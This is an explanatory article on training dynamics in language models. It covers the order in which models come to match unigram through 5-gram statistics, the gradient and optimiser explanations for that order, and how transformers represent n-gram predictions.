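Chang and colleagues found the sequence of five peaks in one small transformer design trained on one collection of web pages. Michaelov and colleagues looked for it in 81 training runs, with three architectures, two corpora and sizes from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They found the same order in all of them, but the timing varied a lot, and nobody has yet explained why.

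### The 81 training runs

Pythia models account for 55 of the runs, all trained on the Pile. The five smallest sizes have ten runs each, because van der Wal and colleagues added repeats, and the five sizes with 1 billion or more parameters have one each.

Another eight runs trained GPT-2 models for Mistral, a Stanford project to train language models reproducibly. Four of the models have 117 million parameters and four have 345 million. Each model trained on OpenWebText for 400,000 steps of about half a million tokens.

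Michaelov and colleagues trained the other 18 models themselves to compare architectures. They used a Pythia-style transformer with 160 million parameters, an RWKV model with 169 million and a Mamba model with 130 million, and trained each with the same six random seeds. For each seed, all three architectures received the same batches of OpenWebText in the same order, with the same tokeniser. Differences between the architectures therefore can't come from the text, but they could come from the training settings, because the researchers used each architecture's customary settings where possible.

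Each of these 18 runs lasted only 4,000 steps of 524,288 tokens, or about 2.1 billion tokens, which a Pythia model processes in its first 1,000 steps.

### Peaks in order of length

In every model, the n-gram correlations peaked in order, from unigrams to 5-grams. As the correlation with longer n-grams rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell, so the models moved away from their earlier predictions.

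Random seeds made little difference. On most of the graphs, the 95% confidence intervals are too narrow to see. The exceptions are the first ten steps of the smaller Pythia models, when they have learned almost nothing, and one odd checkpoint late in one of the larger GPT-2 runs. This is reassuring about the five largest Pythia models, which have only one run each.

The three architectures also made very similar predictions, even though only the transformer can look back directly at every earlier token. From step 80 onwards, after about 42 million tokens, the log-probabilities from any two of the 18 runs had a correlation of at least 0.93.

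Close agreement around the unigram peak is expected, as with repeated runs of a single design. The correlation never fell below 0.93 later in training, when the models were using longer contexts, and this is more informative.

The short runs are most limiting for the longest n-grams. If a curve is still rising at step 4,000, its highest observed point is just the last checkpoint. The evidence on Mamba and RWKV is therefore stronger for the early peaks than for the late ones, and it doesn't show how far these models would move away from 5-gram predictions with more training.

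### Separating frequency from longer contexts

Because 5-gram probability overlaps with frequency, a plain correlation can't tell us which of the two a model is following. Michaelov and colleagues dealt with this by fitting a linear regression at each checkpoint:

model log-probability ≈ b₁ × unigram log-probability + b₅ × 5-gram log-probability + bₛ × semantic similarity

A word's semantic similarity to its context is a rough measure of whether the word fits the topic of the sentence. The regression sets the three weights to bring the right-hand side as close as possible to the model's actual log-probabilities across all 77,999 test words. The researchers first rescaled every variable to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 so that the weights are comparable.

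Each weight describes the effect of one variable when the other two stay the same. Suppose b₁ is 0.3, and two words have the same 5-gram probability and the same similarity to their contexts. If one word's unigram log-probability is two standard deviations higher, the regression predicts the model's log-probability for it will be 0.6 standard deviations higher.

The weights changed in three phases, which were much the same in every model:

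- In phase 1, the unigram weight climbs from about zero to its maximum, which coincides with the peak in the unigram correlation. The similarity weight rises too. The 5-gram weight doesn't rise at all, and even dips slightly below zero.
- In phase 2, the unigram weight falls while the 5-gram weight rises sharply.
- In phase 3, all the weights change more slowly and begin to settle. The unigram weight is smaller than at its peak but still above zero.

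The 5-gram weight stays flat in phase 1 when the regression accounts for frequency, so any early rise in the plain 5-gram correlation must come from the overlap with frequency.

### How much the regression explains

R², the usual measure of a regression's fit, is the share of the variation in the model's log-probabilities that the weighted sum accounts for. It peaked at between 0.86 and 0.98, depending on the model, when the unigram weight was at its maximum. After that it fell quickly along with the unigram weight, but it levelled off in models with fewer than about 500 million parameters and never dropped below 0.5 even in the largest. The only other checkpoints with a poor fit are at the very start of training, up to step 128 in the smallest Pythia model, step 64 in the next smallest and step 32 in the rest.

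The regression was unlikely to overfit the test set because it used so many words and only three predictors. To check, the researchers used the same weights to predict log-probabilities for another 39,474 words, and the fit hardly changed.

Michaelov and colleagues report in their abstract that three simple heuristics explain up to 98% of the variance in the models' behaviour. This maximum occurs when a model is doing little more than reproducing word frequencies. In a fully trained large model, the heuristics leave up to half of the variance unexplained. The researchers point out that the fit falls furthest in the largest Pythia models, which by then also do better than the small ones on standard tests of language ability. They suggest that these models are responding to more complex cues. That seems likely, although some of the unexplained variance could come from simple cues that a 5-gram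 model can't take into account, such as a word repeated from ten words earlier.

### Why frequency keeps its own weight

The unigram weight is still positive at the end of training, even though the models have had plenty of time to learn longer contexts and the 5-gram probability already reflects how common a word is after the previous four. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that the models give common words more probability than their 5-gram probabilities justify.

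Sparse counts could also explain at least part of the positive unigram weight. Suppose a four-word context occurs only twice in the corpus, once before "house" and once before "hovel". The 5-gram model gives each word a probability of 1/2. A good prediction would still favour "house", because two examples are very weak evidence and "house" is a far more common word. Good predictions will therefore favour common words more than raw 5-gram counts do, and Stupid Backoff doesn't correct those counts. A positive unigram weight isn't enough to show that a model relies on frequency too much.

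The differences between model sizes are better evidence, because the researchers compared every Pythia size with the same counts on the same words. Unreliable counts therefore can't easily explain why the unigram weight ends up higher in the small models than in the large ones.

### Semantic similarity

Earlier work gave Michaelov and colleagues reason to expect an effect of meaning. In one experiment they cite, the transformer BERT had to fill the gap in "I want to become a ___", and it gave "pilot" a higher probability when the word "airplane" came before the sentence.

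To measure similarity, the researchers used fastText, a program that represents each word as a vector, or list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. They averaged the vectors of the words before the test word and calculated the cosine similarity between this average and the test word's vector, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. They also tried a weighted average that favours the latest words, but this made little difference. For example, four words of context would get weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

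The choice of vectors mattered more, at least in the plain correlations. With vectors from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, the correlation between similarity and the models' log-probabilities peaked at about the same time as the unigram correlation. With vectors from Wikipedia, it was lower and peaked around the same time as the trigram correlation. This is probably because the Common Crawl similarities have a correlation of 0.67 to 0.69 with unigram log-probability, compared with 0.34 or 0.35 for the Wikipedia ones. Most of the difference disappeared once the regression accounted for unigram and 5-gram probability. With both sets of vectors, similarity had a positive weight that appeared early and lasted throughout training.

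This weight unexpectedly appears in phase 1, when the models have barely begun to use context. This may be because similarity partly measures what kind of word the test word is. Words such as "of" and "the" probably lie fairly close to the average of almost any English sentence, so a model could favour words with high similarity without using the sentence.

Later in training, the weight more plausibly comes from context. A sentence that mentions a harbour and a captain makes "ship" more likely, even if neither word is among the last four. But fastText derives its vectors from which words occur near one another, so similarity may be another co-occurrence statistic, one that covers a longer distance and depends less on word order. The regression can't separate this from a grasp of meaning, and the researchers say they have no direct evidence that similarity plays a causal role.

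### Different corpora

The order was the same for models trained on the Pile and models trained on OpenWebText. Michaelov and colleagues also repeated the regressions with n-gram counts from the other corpus, using OpenWebText counts for the Pythia models and Pile counts for the rest. The weights and the fit hardly changed.

This makes it unlikely that the phases depend on peculiarities of one corpus, but the test isn't very demanding, because both collections are mainly English and include a lot of web text. Ordinary lower-case words should therefore have similar frequencies in the two. Models of Chinese, Finnish or computer code would be a harder test. In Finnish, for example, a single word often carries information that English spreads over several, which could change how much each extra word of context improves prediction.

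### Large models move further from short n-grams

Small and large models end training with similar correlations with 5-gram predictions, but the large models' correlations with unigram and bigram predictions fall much further after their peaks than the small models' do. The regression weights follow the same pattern, with the unigram weight falling less and the 5-gram weight rising less in small models.

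Michaelov and colleagues think small models may rely on short contexts because they have less capacity. A network with 14 million parameters can't store much about rare combinations of words, and predicting from the last word or two is a reasonable substitute.

Belrose and colleagues' results on artificial unigram and bigram text appear to suggest the opposite. Late in training, the smaller Pythia models' loss on this text seemed to start rising again. The larger models did better, even though their predictions on ordinary text had moved further from those of unigram and bigram models.

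The two results are compatible. A large model uses better information than word pairs to predict ordinary text. It is also better than a small model at adapting to text generated from word pairs, which has no other patterns to use. Belrose and colleagues also speculate that large models have enough capacity to keep the n-gram features they learned early on, while in small models later learning displaces them.

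### When the peaks fall

The peaks may come in a consistent order, but they occur at different training steps. The unigram peak is the easiest to compare because several groups have measured when it occurs. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) reports the Kullback-Leibler divergence between each of two Pythia models' predictions and the token frequencies of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, using about 125,000 positions and 19 checkpoints. The table lists the checkpoints with the lowest divergence alongside the correlation peak from Chang and colleagues' runs. The last row shows when Belrose and colleagues found the early minimum in loss on their artificial unigram and bigram text.

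| Models | Tokens per step | Step of closest match | Tokens of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, 124M | 32,768 | about 1,000 | 33 million |
| Pythia-410M | 2,097,152 | 256 | 537 million |
| Pythia-1B | 2,097,152 | 128 | 268 million |
| Pythia, 14M to 12B (unigram and bigram text) | 2,097,152 | 64 to 256 | 134 to 537 million |

The models reached their closest matches at different points, whether training is measured in steps or tokens. Pythia-1B took about an eighth as many steps as the GPT-2-style models, but about eight times as many tokens. Given the spacing of the checkpoints, Pythia-1B's true closest match could be anywhere between steps 64 and 256. Even that whole range is well before step 1,000 and represents at least four times as many tokens as the GPT-2-style models needed.

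The rows also use different measures, but that can't be the whole explanation. Michaelov and colleagues used the same correlation for all their models and had the same difficulty. Their OpenWebText models processed a quarter as many tokens per step as Pythia, so if the amount of text determined the timing, they should have needed four times as many steps to enter each phase. They generally needed fewer steps than Pythia.

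Batch size is one possible reason Pythia needs so many more tokens. A larger batch gives a better estimate of how to adjust the weights, but the model still makes only one adjustment per batch. Common words appear often enough that even a small batch gives a good estimate of their frequencies. If "the" makes up 6% of a text, a batch of 32,768 tokens contains nearly 2,000 examples of it. A Pythia batch contains about 126,000, which can't improve the estimate by much, so most of the extra text in Pythia's early batches may be wasted for common words. None of these studies tested this by changing the batch size alone.

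The learning rate probably matters too. During Chang and colleagues' long warm-up, it probably averaged about a twentieth of its maximum over the first 1,000 steps, making them equivalent to about 50 steps at the full rate. If the timing of the unigram peak depends on the total amount of adjustment, the same model without warm-up might reach that peak near step 50. This is a rough calculation, and training without warm-up can be unstable, but it shows that a step number means little without the learning-rate schedule.

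Belrose and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of warm-up. They retrained Pythia-14M and Pythia-70M with a warm-up of 14,300 steps, a tenth of the whole run, and found no consistent change in the overall shape of the loss curves. The rise and fall in resemblance to n-gram models therefore doesn't seem to be an artefact of a particular warm-up length, though its timing could still have shifted. By the same rough calculation, a warm-up ten times longer would delay a peak by a factor of about 3.2 (the square root of 10), as long as the peak falls within warm-up both times. That is a shift of only one or two checkpoints when checkpoints double in step number. Fehlauer and colleagues, who studied repeated Pythia runs, also warn that warm-up covers the period when predictions change fastest and could distort the pattern.

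Model size also affects when the phases occur, but not consistently. They generally come earlier in larger Pythia models, as with Pythia-1B and Pythia-410M in the table. Batch size and training text can't explain this, since Biderman and colleagues kept both the same for every size. Larger models usually have lower learning rates, which should delay their peaks if anything. But in the GPT-2 models trained on OpenWebText, the phases came earlier in the smaller model. With only two sizes to compare, this result is hard to interpret.

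### Newer and larger models

A 12-billion-parameter model from 2023 is small by current standards. The natural next models to test are the OLMo family, which the Allen Institute for AI releases with their training data and many checkpoints, but few of those checkpoints come early enough in training to show this order.

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses a special series of 37 early checkpoints from the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, saved every 1,000 steps from step 0 to step 36,000. By the last checkpoint, the model had trained on about 76 billion tokens, or 2.1 million per step, which is almost the same as Pythia. If OLMo 2's unigram peak also falls between steps 64 and 256, the series misses it, because there are no checkpoints between steps 0 and 1,000. The OLMo 3 checkpoints listed in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*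 (2026) have the same gap. According to *Learning is Forgetting* (2026), the checkpoints of SmolLM2, another family of small open models, start later in training than OLMo 2's.

Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing this on larger models, in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison in Language Models*. They asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. At each checkpoint, they worked out whether a model's answers were best explained by how often each name had appeared in training so far, by which name came first in the question, or by the correct answer. In OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, frequency best explained the answers at first, then position, then the correct answer, although some phases were missing for some tasks and sizes.

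This extends the early role of frequency to a model nearly three times the size of the largest Pythia. But a choice between two names is a much narrower test than surprisal across ordinary text, and it gives no evidence about bigrams or trigrams. Chan and colleagues' OLMo checkpoints also begin only at step 1,000. In the 163-million-parameter models they trained themselves, the frequency phase peaked at step 200 and had faded by step 1,000, so they may well have caught only the end of it in the larger models.

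For longer n-grams, the evidence from OLMo is indirect. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, studied the vectors that models compute for the last token of a text. In both OLMo 2 and Pythia, these vectors collapsed towards a few directions during learning-rate warm-up, then spread out over many more, and later became concentrated again.

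In Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, Li and colleagues also compared the probabilities of trivia answers with the predictions of an n-gram model that uses the longest context found in the corpus. For 89% of predictions, the matching stretch of text was no more than five tokens long. The rank correlation between Pythia's probabilities and the n-gram predictions rose while the Pythia models' vectors were spreading out, peaked near the end of that period, and then levelled off or fell slightly. The correlation might follow the same pattern in OLMo 2, whose vectors change in a similar way, but the researchers made the n-gram comparison only for Pythia.

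Michaelov and colleagues suggest that next-token prediction itself may be the main reason for the shared order. On their conference poster, they leave open whether any system learning this task must pass through the n-gram phases. Their models also had other things in common besides the task. They all learned by gradually adjusting their weights, and they all trained on natural text, in which a few words are very common and most are rare.

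When Chan and colleagues trained their small models on text selected so that every country appeared about equally often, the frequency phase became much weaker. It nearly disappeared when they also evened out the frequencies in their added practice questions. The task was still next-token prediction, so at least for this kind of question, the early frequency phase also depends on the distribution of words in the training text.

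## Why does early training look like frequency prediction?

A model that can't yet use context predicts best by giving each token a probability equal to its overall frequency. This unigram distribution is also easy to learn, because one adjustment per token improves the average prediction across the whole text. If all tokens were equally common, learning their frequencies wouldn't improve on a uniform guess, which fits Chan and colleagues' results with evened-out frequencies.

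### The gradient for a single score

A language model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores to probabilities with a formula called the softmax:

P(token v given its context) = e^(score of v) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all tokens

Suppose that training can change only one number for each token v, written z_v, which the model adds to the token's score in every context. Some networks have numbers like this, called output biases. The gradient for z_v is the rate at which the loss changes as z_v increases. For a single position in the text, it is p_v − 1 if v is the token that occurs there and p_v if it isn't, where p_v is the probability the model gave to v. The token v occurs at a fraction f_v of positions, so the average is:

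gradient for z_v = p_v − f_v

(This is for a loss in natural logarithms. In bits, the gradient is 1.44 times as large.)

Gradient descent moves each number in the opposite direction to its gradient, in proportion to the gradient's size. It therefore raises a token's score when its predicted probability p_v is below its frequency f_v, and lowers the score when p_v is above f_v. It stops when the two are equal for every token. Since nothing else affects the scores here, the model then predicts the unigram distribution in every context.

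In this four-token example, the model initially gives each token a probability of 0.25. The fourth column shows its probabilities after one step with a learning rate of 1.

| Token | Frequency | First gradient | Probability after one step | Surprisal at the start | Surprisal at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.317 | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| B | 0.25 | 0 | 0.247 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
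| C | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.218 | 2 bits | 3 bits |
| D | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.218 | 2 bits | 3 bits |

The average surprisal is 2 bits for the uniform guess, 1.88 after one step and 1.75 for the unigram distribution, which is the lowest average possible for a fixed prediction.

Tokens C and D end up with higher surprisal than they started with, as "lollipop" did in Chang and Bergen's LSTM. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues note the same initial rise for rare classes in a simple linear model with an output bias (*Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, 2024).

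### Models without an output bias

GPT-2 has no output bias, but models with its design still go through a frequency phase. They can get the same effect from the hidden state, the list of numbers that the last layer computes from the context. The unembedding matrix contains a list of the same length for each token, called the token's row. The model multiplies the matching entries of the hidden state and the row and adds up the products to get the token's score. We can split every hidden state into the average over all contexts and whatever is left:

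score of v = (average hidden state · row of v) + (context-specific part · row of v)

The first term is the same in every context, so it does the job of z_v.

Training can set this term very quickly. Kunstner and colleagues calculate the first gradient for each row in a linear model whose weights start at zero. If there are V tokens, the gradient for the row of v is:

(1/V) × (average hidden state) − f_v × (average hidden state just before v)

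(They print it with the opposite sign.) At the start of training, the hidden states contain little usable information about the next token, so the two averages are almost the same. The gradient is then roughly (1/V − f_v) times the average hidden state. Since p_v starts at 1/V, the factor in brackets is again p_v − f_v. One update moves the rows of common tokens towards the average hidden state and the rows of rare tokens away from it. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar effect in full-sized models, where each training example pulls the row of the correct token towards the hidden state and pushes the other rows away.

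In trained GPT-2 models, part of this shared component comes from a learned vector that the model adds to every hidden state just before the unembedding matrix. In *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of removing this vector. In the smallest GPT-2, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's average predictions and word frequencies rose from 0.14 to 0.83, and common words lost probability to rare ones. In the largest, it rose only from 0.14 to 0.17, so larger models must encode most of the frequency information somewhere else.

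In *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings*, Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024) used linear regression to predict the logarithm of each token's average probability from its row in the output embedding matrix. The regression accounted for 86 to 89% of the variation in four models with 137 million to 6 billion parameters. By editing a token's row along the direction the regression found, they could raise or lower its average probability by a factor of up to 20. In Pythia, they could already predict corpus frequency from the rows very early in training, before the weights had moved noticeably towards their final values.

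### Why context has less effect at first

Suppose we give the model another adjustable number, b_uv, which it adds to the score of v only when the previous token is u. The gradient is:

gradient for b_uv = f_u × [p_v − P(v given u)]

The factor f_u appears because only positions that follow u contribute. If "the" makes up 6% of a text, the numbers for what follows "the" get feedback at about one position in 17, while the z_v numbers get it at every position.

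Summing these gradients over all possible previous tokens gives p_v − f_v, the gradient for z_v. Some previous tokens make v more likely than its overall frequency and others make it less likely, but these differences cancel in the sum. In the four-sentence corpus about cats and mats, "mat" has a frequency of 1/16. After "the", which precedes a quarter of all tokens, its probability is 1/4, which adds 1/4 × (1/4 − 1/16) = 3/64 to the sum of differences. "Mat" never occurs at the other three quarters of positions, which adds 3/4 × (0 − 1/16) = −3/64. An adjustment that applies in every context can therefore reflect only the overall frequency of "mat".

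Something similar happens in the hidden states of a neural network, although it doesn't have a separate number for each pair of tokens. At the start of training, each hidden state combines a shared component with a part that depends on the context in a fairly arbitrary way. Across the hidden states that precede "mat", the context-specific parts point in many different directions, so averaging mostly cancels them. The average of 100 unrelated vectors of equal length is only about a tenth as long as each of them, but the shared component keeps its full length. Some of the context-specific part remains because contexts like "on the" precede "mat" more often than chance, and the model later learns from this remainder.

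In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) tested the role of the shared component with images. They trained networks without biases to classify handwritten digits. At first, the networks' outputs moved towards the average of all the correct answers, whichever digit they were given. When the researchers placed each kind of digit in its own part of a larger image, so that images of different digits didn't overlap, this early phase disappeared. Human volunteers who learned a similar task over three days also began with a bias towards the average answer, though the researchers couldn't tell whether the cause was the same.

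Rubruck and colleagues also prove that a simplified network with no nonlinear steps must learn the average answer first if it has bias terms and the data have a certain symmetry. In a two-layer version, the network's response to each pattern in the data initially grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to the pattern's strength. By the time the response to the strongest pattern has grown a thousandfold, the response to a pattern half as strong has grown only about 32-fold. A moderate difference in strength can therefore produce a clear order of learning. Language models are nonlinear and have a different loss, so the proof doesn't apply to them directly, but they too have a component that all contexts share and a strongly uneven distribution of answers.

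Small starting weights further weaken the influence of context early in training. *Context Staircase* (Yao, Hang and Xu, 2026) shows that the influence of each additional context token on a network's first updates includes another small factor. The simplest statistic in the paper already uses one token of context, so this result helps explain the learning of bigrams and longer n-grams more than the frequency phase. Both results are examples of the distributional simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn low-order statistics of their data before higher-order ones.

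### Why the correlation with frequency falls

A model can learn to use context without giving up what it knows about frequency. A good model still gives "the" an average probability close to its frequency, but the probability is much higher in some contexts than in others. We can separate the two influences:

log P(token given its context) = log P(token) + pointwise mutual information

Pointwise mutual information measures how much more probable the context makes the token. In the small corpus, "the" makes "mat" four times as probable, so the pointwise mutual information is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. With "on the" it is 3 bits. The context lowers the surprisal of "mat" by exactly these amounts.

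To see what this does to the correlation, write s_u for the standard deviation of log P(token) across the test tokens and s_m for the standard deviation of the pointwise mutual information. If we assume that the two terms are uncorrelated, the covariance between their sum and log P(token) is s_u², and the standard deviation of the sum is √(s_u² + s_m²). The correlation with frequency is therefore:

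r = s_u ÷ √(s_u² + s_m²)

If s_u is 3 bits, r is 1 when context has no influence, 0.95 when s_m is 1 bit, 0.71 when it is 3 bits and 0.6 when it is 4 bits. Frequency influences surprisal equally strongly in all four cases. The correlation falls only because context also makes the surprisals vary.

For a checkpoint, s_m describes the model's own adjustments for context, which may be much smaller than the true values. An untrained model's random weights make its predictions vary slightly in ways unrelated to frequency, so r is close to 0. It rises as the frequency part grows larger than the random part, and it falls once the adjustments for context become large. This could also be why Michaelov and colleagues found that the unigram correlation fell further in large models than in small ones, since large models presumably make bigger adjustments.

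The assumption that the two terms are uncorrelated holds only approximately. Context can't lower a token's surprisal below 0, so the pointwise mutual information of "the" can't exceed about 4.1 bits, whereas that of "polyphonic" could reach 19.1. Context therefore tends to lower the surprisal of rare tokens more, which makes the two terms negatively correlated and r lower than the formula predicts. If s_u and s_m are equal and the correlation between the terms is −0.3, r is 0.59 instead of 0.71. Chang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.632 between 5-gram log-probability and log frequency. This would imply that s_m is about 1.2 times s_u if the terms were uncorrelated, but their negative correlation means the true ratio is probably lower.

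### Zipf's law and the optimiser

A model gains more from learning token frequencies when they are more unequal. In natural language, word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the kth most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/k. If a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens followed the law exactly, the most common token would make up 8.8% of the text and the ten most common about 26%. Learning these frequencies would lower the average surprisal from 15.6 bits, the value for a uniform guess, to about 10.9. Only about 4,400 tokens would be more common than they would be under a uniform distribution, so the other 45,600 would lose probability at the first update.

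When token frequencies follow Zipf's law, plain gradient descent learns about rare tokens very slowly. Kunstner and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem in which every token has its own weight and the gradient for each weight is proportional to the token's frequency. Too large a step size makes the weight for the most common token unstable. With a step size that brings this weight to its optimum in one step, each step multiplies the error for the kth most common token by 1 − 1/k. The error halves in about 7 steps for the tenth most common token and in about 6,900 for the ten-thousandth.

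Most language models, including Pythia, are trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the gradient's typical size, so weights with small gradients can move as far as weights with large ones. Theorists often replace Adam with sign descent, a simpler method that moves every weight by the same amount in whichever direction lowers the loss.

Kunstner and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text and divided the tokens into ten groups by frequency, each covering about 10% of the text. Gradient descent on small batches made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam made progress on all ten. They then reproduced the difference with images. They started with ten classes of handwritten digits, with about 5,000 images each, and added about 10,000 new classes with five images each, so that the new classes made up half of the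 data. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the new classes, while Adam made progress on them.

Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, worked out how the number of steps grows with the vocabulary. Their model predicts the next token from the previous one with a single table of weights, and it trains on squared error. They assume that overall frequencies and the frequencies after each word both follow Zipf's law. With a vocabulary of d tokens, the number of steps needed to reduce the excess loss to a fraction ε of its starting value grows as:

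gradient descent: d^(1−ε)

sign descent: √d

For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, their formulas imply that gradient descent removes the first half of the excess loss in about 110 steps but needs about 8,500 steps to remove 90% of it. Sign descent removes 90% in about 260 steps. These figures come from the limit of very large vocabularies, but the researchers found similar scaling with real web text.

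In this calculation, the frequency of the previous token determines how quickly gradient descent learns what follows it. Gradient descent quickly learns what follows "the" but takes a very long time to learn what follows "polyphonic". An output bias behaves like a previous token that occurs at every position, so gradient descent learns it faster than any row of the bigram table.

Models trained with Adam still learn frequencies first, which seems to conflict with this argument, because sign descent largely removes the disadvantage of rare tokens. Part of the explanation may be that Adam moves a weight faster when its gradient is more consistent across batches. If the gradient is −1 in every batch, the weight moves at full speed. If it is −1 in 55 batches out of 100 and +1 in the other 45, its average is −0.1 but its typical size is still 1, so the weight moves at about a tenth of that speed.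 The gradient for a common token's overall frequency has the same sign in nearly every early batch, while the gradients for particular contexts fluctuate much more. Frequency also still affects individual tokens under Adam. According to *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025), the vectors for the 100 most common words settle clearly earlier than those for the next 100.

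Researchers still disagree about how much of Adam's advantage comes from Zipf's law. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) reports that gradient descent handles rare tokens well when batches are small. In *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on human DNA with a vocabulary of five tokens, which were about equally common apart from a few details of the encoding, and Adam still did better. They also found that larger batches shifted the advantage towards Adam in language, images, DNA and graphs. The frequency phase doesn't depend on the answer, because the gradient p_v − f_v is the same for every optimiser, but the optimiser can change how long the phase lasts, especially for rare tokens.

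### Starting from the unigram distribution

If models learn frequencies first simply because that is the easiest way to lower the loss, a model that starts with those frequencies should be able to skip this phase. An output bias can easily supply them. Setting each z_v to the natural logarithm of f_v, with all other scores at zero, gives exactly the unigram distribution.

Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues (2022), in *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models*, tried this with transformers that translate between English and either German, Afrikaans or Rundi. Models with ordinary starting weights took hundreds or thousands of updates to reach the unigram distribution. Models with the unigram bias translated better during the first 20,000 updates on five of six datasets, and their final translations were as good or better on five of the six.

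This supports the view that models spend the frequency phase mostly learning something the researchers could have supplied in advance. If the models had needed the phase to prepare for learning context, skipping it should have hurt their performance. The test is indirect, however, because Meister and colleagues measured translation quality and didn't track n-gram correlations. A translation model can also use the source sentence, which gives it much more information about the next word than an ordinary language model has. In ordinary pre-training, the same method should make the unigram correlation high from the start and make the bigram correlation peak earlier.

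Meister and colleagues also found that the output bias hardly changed during training, even when it started at zero. This is consistent with the gradient calculation because the models could learn frequencies much faster through the unembedding matrix. Suppose the average hidden state has 512 entries with a typical size of 0.5. If Adam changes each entry of a token's row by a small amount in the right direction, the token's score changes by about 256 times that amount. Changing the token's output bias by the same small amount changes the score by only that amount. The matrix would therefore have supplied nearly all of the frequency information before the bias had moved far.

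The unigram bias sped up the start of training, and it apparently also captured token frequency in place of the rest of the network. When the researchers removed the bias from the trained models' calculations, the remaining scores no longer favoured common tokens, and even tended to favour rare ones. Removing the bias made no such difference in models where it had started at zero. Meister and colleagues suggest that capturing frequency in the bias frees capacity for more complex patterns. This could explain the better final translations, although a better start could also have lasting effects.

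They also tried the opposite, rewarding models during the early updates for moving away from the unigram distribution. These models were no better than normally trained ones, and some were worse. If learning frequencies first did lasting harm, discouraging it should have improved the models.

Meister and colleagues proposed supplying bigram or trigram statistics in the same way. Magnusson, Smith and Koh (2026) later tested a similar approach in *The COUNT*, using counts of sequences of up to six tokens in ordinary language models with up to 1 billion parameters. Combining the counts with the models' output during pre-training worked no better than doing so only after training. Using counts to predict common sequences therefore didn't help the networks learn the rest, which is evidence against the capacity explanation, at least for longer n-grams. Models given the counts as an extra input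 did much better. Ordinary transformers needed 46 to 89% more computation to reach the same loss.

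## Why do models learn longer contexts later?

Token frequencies are relevant at every position in a text, but what tends to follow "the" is relevant only after "the", and what tends to follow "on the" is relevant even less often. A transformer also has to do more to use two words of context than to use one.

### What each order requires of a transformer

A transformer starts by giving each token a vector, called its embedding. Each layer adds something to this vector without erasing what was there, so the embedding of the current token can pass straight through to the unembedding matrix. This is enough for bigram predictions. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, show how a single matrix W could hold a whole table of them:

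W = the sum, over all pairs of tokens u and v, of log P(v given u) × (row of v) × (embedding of u)

Here, multiplying the two vectors gives a grid that contains every entry of one times every entry of the other. Suppose the embeddings all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and the same is true of the rows. Multiplying W by the embedding of "the" then removes every term except those for "the", and multiplying the result by the row of "mat" leaves log P("mat" given "the"). The softmax turns these scores back into the bigram probabilities. A model with 512 entries per vector can't keep 50,000 embeddings exactly at right angles, but random vectors come close. The dot product of two of them is typically about 1/√512, or 0.04, so the stored table is only slightly inaccurate.

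A trigram model also needs the token before the current one, and the current token's embedding contains no information about it. Transformers get this information through attention. An attention head assigns weights to the current position and all earlier ones, then adds the weighted average of their vectors to the current vector. To fetch the previous token, a head has to put nearly all its weight one position back. Before training, the weights are almost equal, so with 100 tokens of context the previous token makes up only about 1% of the average.

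The model then has to combine the two tokens, and adding up a separate contribution from each isn't enough. Take the word "bun", which is likely after "hot dog" but not after "hot day", "big dog" or "big day". If each word makes its own contribution to the score of "bun", then:

score after "hot dog" = score after "hot day" + score after "big dog" − score after "big day"

If the score of "bun" is 10 below that of "and" in the other three contexts, it must also be 10 below after "hot dog". Bietti and colleagues note that any linear layer has this limitation and that nonlinear layers can avoid it. For example, let a be 1 if the earlier word is "hot" and 0 otherwise, and let b be 1 if the current word is "dog" and 0 otherwise. A unit that computes max(0, a + b − 1) then outputs 1 after "hot dog" and 0 in the other three contexts.

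With each additional token of context, a model has one more token to fetch and many more combinations to handle, but it doesn't necessarily need more layers. Svete and Cotterell (2024) prove in *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models* that a transformer with one layer and one attention head can reproduce any n-gram model. The head mixes the previous tokens in proportions that work like decimal digits, so a token that appears both one and three positions back gets the value 0.101. A feed-forward network reads the digits to identify the context, and the output matrix holds a set of probabilities for each possible context. For trigrams with a vocabulary of 50,000, that means 2.5 billion sets of probabilities, so the proof shows what a transformer could do in principle but is little evidence of what training produces. Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2023) prove in *State space models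 can express n-gram languages* that state-space models can also match any n-gram model as closely as desired, with one hidden neuron for each context.

The demands of attention can't fully explain why models learn longer contexts later, because Michaelov and colleagues found the same order in Mamba and RWKV models, which don't use attention. The text itself must also favour short contexts.

### Longer contexts are rarer and add less

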